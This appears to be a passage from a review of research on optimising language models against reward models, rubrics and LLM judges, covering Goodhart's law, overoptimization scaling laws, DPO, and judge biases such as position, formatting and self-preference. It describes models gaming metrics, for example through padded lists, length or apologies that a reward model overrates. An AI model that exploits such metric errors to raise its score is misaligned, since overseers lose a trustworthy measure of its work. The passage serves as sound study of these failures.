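The largest gain was on requirements, which the rubric measured most directly. The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated. That weakness had shown up during training, when Goel and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the same plans. The grades for economy from the model's own frozen copy kept rising, while Claude's fell. The experts' answers on feasibility suggest that Claude's grades were right.

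The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but later plans contained unnecessary detail that earned no further credit from Claude. The team therefore used the model from step 100, and experts did not evaluate plans from later steps. Claude had helped select both the training data and the stopping point, so only the experts were fully held-out evaluators.

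All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, the expected numbers of unanimous choices would have been about 34 and three. The study is therefore good evidence that training helped on average, but the experts seem to have agreed little about which particular plans were better. A panel of three LLM judges agreed only modestly with the experts' majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

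The experts compared the trained model's plans with those of the same model before training, not with plans written by researchers or by GPT-5, which the LLM judges scored well above the trained model. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' answers to the question about outcomes were predictions. The team also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from several sciences, but only LLM judges graded those models' plans, so it is unknown whether specialists in those fields would have found the same gains.

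### Greetings and stories

LLM judges have also supplied the training reward for creative writing. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese holiday and congratulatory greetings. The judge marked each greeting as good or bad according to written principles, which the researchers had refined by testing the judge on bad greetings designed to deceive it. Trained evaluators, both interns and full-time employees, then rated the trained model's greetings. The table gives the percentage that passed for common occasions such as New Year and more everyday ones such as buying a car.

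| Model | Common: judge | Common: people | Ordinary: judge | Ordinary: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| Supervised training | 92.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Training on the judge's verdicts | 96.6 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 92.4 |

For greetings, the judge's pass rates and human raters' differed by no more than three percentage points, even for the model trained to score well with the judge. Human raters also passed more of that model's greetings than DeepSeek-V3's, by 2.0 points on common occasions and 6.8 points on ordinary ones.

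The scale was coarse, however. Evaluators gave one to three points for each of five qualities, including language, creativity and emotional effect, and a greeting passed if its weighted average was at least two. The share that passed, which Wei and colleagues call the "excellence rate", is closer to a rate of acceptable texts. It can't be used to tell decent greetings from delightful ones, and it wouldn't show whether the trained model had begun to write nearly the same greeting for everyone.

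Longer fiction is a harder test. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue a story from its characters, earlier plot and an outline. Their reward model writes an analysis of two continuations before choosing one. They trained it on professional screenwriters' choices and on cases where several strong language models agreed. On 500 new pairs, it picked the screenwriters' choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

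The researchers then had people compare the finished stories on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained with a conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The win rate against Gemini is 67%, counting ties as half a win. This is direct evidence that people liked the results, but Li and colleagues do not say how many raters took part in this comparison or whether they were screenwriters. They also give no automatic score for the same stories, so we can't tell whether the lead with human raters was larger or smaller than it would have been on an automatic metric.

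The conventional reward model in the table, which outputs only a number, matched the screenwriters' judgments just 54.1% of the time. In a further test, the researchers changed only the reward model used in training, and people preferred the stories from the model trained with the more accurate one 62.7% of the time. A reward model that is wrong about nearly a third of pairs can evidently still improve a story-writing model, provided its errors don't all push the stories in the same direction.

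### Feedback on stories

The clearest recent mismatch is in feedback on short stories. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to comment on short stories. Three small reward models, trained on 1,920 comments that people had rated, scored each new comment for priority (whether it addresses the story's worst problem), specificity (whether it fits only this story) and actionability (whether following it would improve the story). The reward was the average of the three scores.

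Five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing each rated the same 600 comments from 1 to 5. The comments came in equal numbers from four systems and three story collections. Three of the systems were versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The reward models' scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three collections.

| Version of Gemma | Priority: reward model | Priority: people | Actionability: reward model | Actionability: people | Constructive overall: people |
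|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.67 | 4.23 | 0.76 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Trained on all three scores | 0.87 | 4.24 | 0.86 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Trained on actionability only | 0.83 | 4.45 | 0.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training on all three scores raised the reward model's priority score by 0.20, a fifth of the whole scale, while the human rating rose by 0.01. The human rating of 4.23 out of 5 still had room to rise, since the version trained only on actionability reached 4.45, even though its priority score from the reward model was lower than that of the version trained on all three. The reward model for priority had also been the least accurate of the three from the start, with scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.54, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity.

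People did find the comments from both trained versions significantly more constructive than those from the untrained one. The two trained versions had almost the same average across the three reward scores, but their human ratings differed by 0.32 points. A panel of three larger language models that had no part in the training had already ranked the actionability version first in all three collections, so in this case the panel was a better guide to human ratings than the reward was.

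The fourth system was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose comments averaged 3.19 for constructiveness. Stahl and colleagues credit their approach for their lead over Gemini, but the untrained Gemma already scored 0.36 points higher than Gemini. The raters also disagreed a good deal with each other. They judged the comments without seeing any revised stories, so their ratings don't measure whether following the advice would improve a writer's fiction.

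### Checking the judge and checking the result

Some studies use human raters only to confirm that an LLM judge is reliable. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), for example, presents a method for improving prompts automatically. The researchers chose 20 examples on which an LLM judge gave different scores to answers produced with the method's prompts and with a rival method's prompts. Ten graduate students compared the answers, and on average 87% of them sided with the judge.

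The students' agreement rate is useful evidence about the judge, but it doesn't measure how often people preferred the new method. If the judge had favoured the new method in ten examples and the rival in the other ten, and the students had agreed every time, agreement would be 100% even though the new method had won only half the comparisons. The selection also left out every example the judge scored as a tie, where people might well have had a preference.

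The same distinction applies to the 68.3% agreement between Alibaba's reward model and screenwriters. That figure alone would not have shown whether readers liked the stories the model helped to produce. A reward model's accuracy on existing texts is a poor guide to how accurately it will score texts optimised to get high scores from it, as OpenAI's heavily optimised summaries had shown.

### What differed between the cases

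The training signal probably explains much of the contrast. ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is readable, so training on it could damage readability without lowering the score. Reward models and rubrics cover more of what people care about, and the results were mostly better. Where a reward covered a quality badly, as with economy in research plans and priority in story feedback, human ratings of that quality were weak or unchanged.

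Rubrics may also suit plans better than stories. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares predictions based on written criteria with those of a fuller model that isn't limited to them. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. The best set of written criteria reached 0.69 in predicting which papers peer reviewers accepted, and the fuller model reached 0.78, a gap of 0.09. The gap was 0.14 for predicting upvotes on creative writing. Written criteria seem to miss more of what readers like in a story than of what reviewers like in a paper, although upvotes depend on more than quality, and reviewing a finished paper differs from judging a plan.

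Developers can try to specify more of the qualities that their metrics miss. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, uses an LLM judge whose rubric penalises predictable plots and clichés. Its developers derived those penalties from comparisons between model-written and human-written stories. Alibaba instead learned from screenwriters' choices, which can in principle capture preferences that nobody has put into words. But its conventional reward model also had preference data and did barely better than chance, so such data are not sufficient.

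The amount of optimisation is harder to compare, because one team reports KL divergence, another reports training steps, and several give neither. The better results from Salesforce, OpenAI and Meta all came with some limit on optimisation. Salesforce's combined version kept its supervised objective, and OpenAI penalised its models for moving away from their starting point. Goel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, dropped that penalty after finding that a smaller model improved more without it, as judged by Claude. They relied on a word limit and stopped training early instead. No particular limit seems essential, but all three teams' experiments produced worse text or suspect gains when optimisation was limited too little.

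The results also depended on who the raters were and what they were asked. Crowd workers needed no special skill to notice that a summary broke off in mid-sentence, while experts took up to 45 minutes to judge a research plan. If the research-plan study had asked only about feasibility, it would have looked like another case in which the automatic score rose but the text got worse.

None of the studies tested its trained model against a workflow that specialists had designed for the task. Ordinary users wrote the Reddit summaries, and the other comparisons were mostly with general-purpose models or earlier versions of the trained model. Perhaps the closest thing to a professional baseline was a journalist's three-sentence opening to a news article. OpenAI's raters gave these openings an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.92 for T5, a model that Google had trained on the news references,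 and 5.25 for OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had trained its model only on Reddit posts, and the model's summaries were little more than a third as long as the journalists' openings.

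## Why can a score keep rising after people stop seeing improvement?

A system can raise its score by writing better texts or by writing texts that the metric overrates. Optimization usually does some of both, and the overrating can keep growing after the texts stop improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for a high score on it. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The law doesn't specify how much optimization is too much, or whether quality will level off or collapse, because those outcomes depend on the metric's errors.

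### Choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Write a text's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is its quality, as careful readers would judge it, and E is the metric's error. Suppose that Q and E are independent across a model's drafts, and that each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This metric is a fairly good one. It correlates with quality at 0.71 and picks the better of two random drafts 75% of the time.

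Now the model writes 100 drafts and the metric picks one. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. To find its expected quality, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

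expected Q at score s = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the score is quality and half is error. The winner's expected quality is about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the draft had been chosen with a perfect metric. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the winner's expected score would rise to 5.0, but its expected quality would fall to 1.25. A large gain on a metric can therefore come from noise in the metric.

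This kind of error makes the gain in quality smaller than the metric's gain, but doesn't reverse it. Expected quality keeps rising, from 1.1 with 10 drafts to 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so a study with few raters might miss the later gains.

The metric still agrees less with readers at high scores. Among the 1% of drafts with the highest scores, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.30, down from 0.71 among all drafts, because the top drafts have similar scores but vary widely in quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law. In their analysis of normally distributed quality and error, the correlation among top scorers approaches zero as the score threshold rises, but expected quality keeps growing. A low correlation among a system's highest-scoring outputs therefore does not prove that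 optimization has stopped working.

### How quality can level off or fall

Rare, large scoring errors can make quality fall. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a feature like this that adds 10 points to its score regardless of its quality, and everything else is as before. The table compares the winner's expected score and quality with and without these extra errors.

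| Drafts | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with rare large errors | Quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

The feature hardly ever appears in a set of 10 drafts, but with 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one draft has it, and that draft will almost certainly win. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 doubles the score but lowers expected quality by about 40%.

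Mathematicians describe such errors with heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines how bad the outcome is. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies texts whose scores exceed a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of these texts falls back to the average of all texts. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected quality rises without limit.

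Kwa and colleagues also show that limiting the KL divergence from the starting model may not help. When scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing a few extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often. Its other outputs can stay almost the same, and so can its average quality.

A fall is also possible without heavy tails, if the size of the error depends on quality. Take an example modelled on one of theirs. Quality again follows the standard normal distribution. For texts within one unit of average quality, the metric's error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. For all other texts, the metric is exactly right. These are the average qualities of texts that score above a given threshold:

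| Score above | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

A text scored without error needs a quality above 3 to pass the last threshold, and only about one text in 740 is that good. Middling texts are common, and the metric's errors on them are large enough to put many more of them above the threshold. Strict selection therefore favours middling texts, even though the metric is unbiased at every level of quality.

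A score can also keep rising because optimization produces texts unlike those the metric learned from. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose readers rate an answer of L hundred words at 6L − L², so their ratings rise up to 300 words and then fall. A developer fits a straight line to answers of 100 and 200 words, which readers rate at 5 and 8, and gets the metric 2 + 3L. It predicts 11 for a 300-word answer, which readers rate at 9, and 17 for a 500-word answer, which readers rate at 5. The metric ranked the original answers perfectly because longer answers were better within that range.

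Even within the familiar range, adding words might not improve an answer. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length can predict quality without causing it. If a system learns to write longer answers without adding information, its scores rise even though the answers are no more useful to readers.

### When readers stop seeing a difference

Metric errors are one cause, but human ratings can also level off because of the readers. Suppose two translations of a manual are both accurate and clear. A learned metric may still score them several tenths of a point apart, since it gives every text a decimal score. Readers who only need to operate the machine have little reason to prefer either version, so they may call a tie or pick one almost at random.

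Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 in strength between two texts gives the better one only a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. In a study with 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points, so the researchers couldn't tell that gap from zero. The new text may be slightly better, as the metric indicates, but the study is too small to confirm it.

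Differences in taste can have the same effect, even when the gaps between texts are large. If half of readers like a formal style and the other half dislike it equally, one group might choose the formal version 88% of the time and the other 12%. The overall win rate is then 50%, however strongly the two groups feel. If the metric rewards formality, a model can keep raising its score by writing more formally without making the average reader any happier.

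Once two systems regularly reach the top band of the WMT scale, raters also have little room left to record that one is better.

The evidence for this part of the explanation is weaker than for metric error, because it comes from models of choice rather than experiments that isolate the effect in real readers. A simulation suggests that close calls are common. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) labelled 300,000 pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry formula and the scores of a large reward model. In 33.6% of the pairs, the label differed from the one the scores alone would have given.

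When human win rates level off, quality may have stopped improving, the remaining improvements may be too small for the study to detect, or readers may disagree about what counts as an improvement. Ties and split votes help distinguish these explanations. A fall in the win rate against a fixed opponent is harder to explain by readers having no preference, because that would only move the rate towards 50%.

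### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. The earlier OpenAI study of summaries had shown people's preferences rising and then falling, but tracing such curves precisely takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred.

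The team set aside a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

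Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of drafts:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing from 100 drafts gives a KL of 3.6 and a d of 1.9. Choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9 and 2.4. For reinforcement learning, the researchers estimated the KL divergence during training.

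They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and found that two formulas fitted the later scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so their values differ between the two formulas.

The best-of-n curve for the gold score is αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1. This corresponds to a KL of 4, or about 147 drafts. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 drafts, the gain has fallen to 0.75. Generating about 150 times as many drafts makes the result worse, while the proxy's score is still rising.

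For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL of about 20, and the gain is 1.8. At d = 8 the gain is down to 1.35. The formula can't be exactly right at the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to accurately predict the results for up to 60,000. They also tried to fit the proxies' own scores, but no simple formula worked well.

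Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. Penalizing KL divergence acted much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

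Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL of 10 can therefore be extreme for one method and mild for another, so no single KL value is the right stopping point for every method.

### What explains the fall

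Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the decline, because with such error the gold score would rise for as long as the proxy's score did. They think ordinary noise lowers α and failures on unfamiliar responses determine β. They also found that β shrinks as the proxy grows, which would fit the idea that larger reward models handle unfamiliar text better.

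Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed errors could be responsible. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two openly available reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with one of the two. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for sequences with exceptionally high scores and found none that would let a model gain much reward at little KL. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed and that the decline at OpenAI came from errors that depend on quality.

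That is plausible, but their test is indirect. They measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and they used different reward models from OpenAI's. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models could have had heavy-tailed errors or that a better search might find some. The two remaining explanations also overlap, because unfamiliar texts are where one would expect errors and quality to become related in new ways.

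### The limits of a gold model

The gold model makes it possible to measure the curves accurately, but it's a substitute for people. One riddle in the paper is about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 drafts, a small proxy chose the usual answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a confused sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Both gold scores fit common sense. With 30,000 drafts, however, the proxy chose a definition of a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

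A single riddle is weak evidence about averages, but it shows that a gold score can rise when a person would judge the answer to be worse. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. All the reward models had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice. In that case, human approval could peak earlier than the gold score.

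The rise and fall is unlikely to be an artefact, since the summarisation study found the same general shape with human raters. The formulas are less certain, so a developer can't rely on α and β from an experiment with a gold model to predict where readers' opinions will peak.

### Direct preference optimization

Overoptimization can occur even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on people's choices between responses.

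Researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of the setting that limits how far a model may move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting points, measured by KL divergence, their win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. With the loosest limits, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model declined most, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

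Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't show which formula is correct. GPT-4 replaced the gold model here, so these curves don't measure human preference either.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that preference data constrain only the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable relative to the starting model, regardless of the probability of C. A model that chooses A and B half the time each can therefore have the same loss as one that almost always chooses C, a response nobody has judged. Real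 models have vastly more possible responses than there are comparisons in the data. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability towards sequences that were absent from the data.

### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not by any clean rule. Aouad and colleagues supply one in a revision of their paper from September 2026. They derive how much quality can improve given M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence. The gain grows roughly as

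√min(log M, K)

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

The argument treats training as a choice among many responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data give no information about any other response, so training can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, which gives the log M term.

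The limit from K comes from a standard inequality in information theory, which states that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, this bound is a straight line in d, and it accounts for the early part of Gao's curves. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of both limits, so neither limit can be tightened by more than that factor.

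In practice, K should therefore grow with log M. Developers who allow less movement than that waste some of their data, while those who allow more risk overoptimization and get no further gain that the data can support. The ceiling rises slowly with more data, by only about 37% from 600 comparisons to 300,000 in the simplest version of the model.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so the test couldn't separate the two. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse for all three proxies.

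The theory explains diminishing returns and a plateau, but not the fall. Its ceiling becomes flat once K exceeds log M. The proof also assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons. The expected score of the chosen response then equals its expected quality, so the score can't exceed quality on average. Real proxies extrapolate, as the length metric did, and the fall must come from errors that the ideal proxy doesn't have. The paper lists tests with human preferences and with actual training as future work.

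### Why good agreement beforehand is not enough

Developers normally choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce very different results. In one case the gold model's score hardly declined as optimization increased, while with a different gold model it declined for nearly all the proxies.

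Those ten models differed mainly in label noise, which probably made accuracy more informative than usual. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 quite different reward models to train four small language models, with a separate reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The language models trained with them by reinforcement learning scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best result came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

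One reason for the mismatch is that the reward model scores different texts in training than in benchmarks. Benchmarks contain a fixed set of responses, often from many models. During training, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, the reward model scores only responses from the model being trained. If these differ a lot from the benchmark's responses, accuracy on the benchmark can be misleading. To address this, Wen and colleagues tested the reward model on responses from the model to be trained. They found no consistent improvement, perhaps because their samples came from the model before optimization and its later responses were different.

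Another reason is that accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but only some of those errors affect training. Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable when its score is above the model's current average, and responses that are already common have the most influence. Shang and colleagues show that overrating a bad response is usually harmless if its score is still below that average or if the model almost never writes it. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because training may otherwise settle on common mediocre responses and neglect better ones that are rare.

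One experiment used prompts that set two conditions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each condition met, and the other gave one point only if the response met both. When one condition was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that condition, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. The half-point reward was therefore the worse training target for that model, even though it gives more information about a response.

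Shang and colleagues used this theory to build a version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses scored below the model's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

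## What do LLM judges reward that human readers do not?

The harm a metric's errors do in training depends on which texts it overrates. Researchers have found several features that LLM judges reward more than human readers do. Some experiments change one feature of a text and check whether the judge's verdict changes, and others give the same texts to LLM judges and people.

Much of this work builds on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). When GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers, it agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In a test designed to provoke errors, LLM judges compared two similar answers to each of 80 questions, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, and in most of the other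 cases it chose whichever answer came first.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues added a reworded copy of the list to the start of the list in 23 answers. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both models also favoured some other models' answers, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own, so the researchers left open whether judges prefer their own writing.

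### Order and formatting

The order of the answers affects newer judges less. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored judges on their susceptibility to 12 biases, where lower is better. For position bias, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 and DeepSeek-R1 7.9. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a recent model, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Evaluators can address this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did.

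Formatting is harder to correct for because it is part of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's susceptibility to attractive formatting was 22.1, more than twice its score for position. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found a larger contrast across five judge models. The models' style bias, usually a preference for markdown over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while their position bias was at most 0.04.

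*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, started from cases where people and judges disagreed. The researchers collected 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public datasets of human preferences and used them to identify features that might have influenced the judges. They then took cases where judges and people had agreed, rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, and counted how often the verdict reversed. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the average rates:

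| Change to the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Recast as a comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| More focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| More professional tone | 15.4% |
| More technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The list format had the strongest effect of the five on GPT-4o too, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

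The judges' original verdicts matched the recorded human choices, so each reversal created a disagreement. A reversal was an error only if readers would have kept their choice after seeing the rewritten answer. Some might have switched, since a comprehensive list can be easier to use than a paragraph or cover more ground. The rates therefore probably overstate the errors, but it's unlikely that readers would have switched as often as GPT-4o did. The researchers also tried subtracting the estimated effect of each feature from the judges' preferences, which corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

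### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge that often chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate these explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with the combined verdicts of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama put that rate at 50.0%. The three outside models put it at 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

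Other models overrated their own answers, small models most of all. The win rate Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers was 21.6 percentage points too high, compared with 0.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. The three outside models were a reasonable standard for average win rates. On 100 examples, they gave one model a win rate of 66%, and human annotators gave it 63%.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 mostly newer models and found no such trend. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and treated answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 as equally good. Each model then judged such pairs in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs of other models' answers,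 with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which the judge had to pick the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Difference | Identified the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
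| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had almost no bias. A model's ability to identify the better answer was a poor predictor of its bias. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model than the one in the table, identified the better answer as often as that model did but favoured its own answers by about 23 points.

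These results depend on how accurately GPT-5 and Gemini measured quality. If GPT-5 and Gemini underrated LongCat's answers, its choice of them may have been correct. To check the method, three human experts grouped answers of similar quality. Their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult.

Yang and colleagues also argue that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general preferences for style and length. That seems too strong. If a judge favors lists and also writes in lists, it will often choose its own answer. But when it compares answers by two other models, the designated target is as likely to lack a list as to have one. The judge's preference for lists would therefore raise the rate at which it chooses its own answers without raising the baseline, and would look like self-preference.

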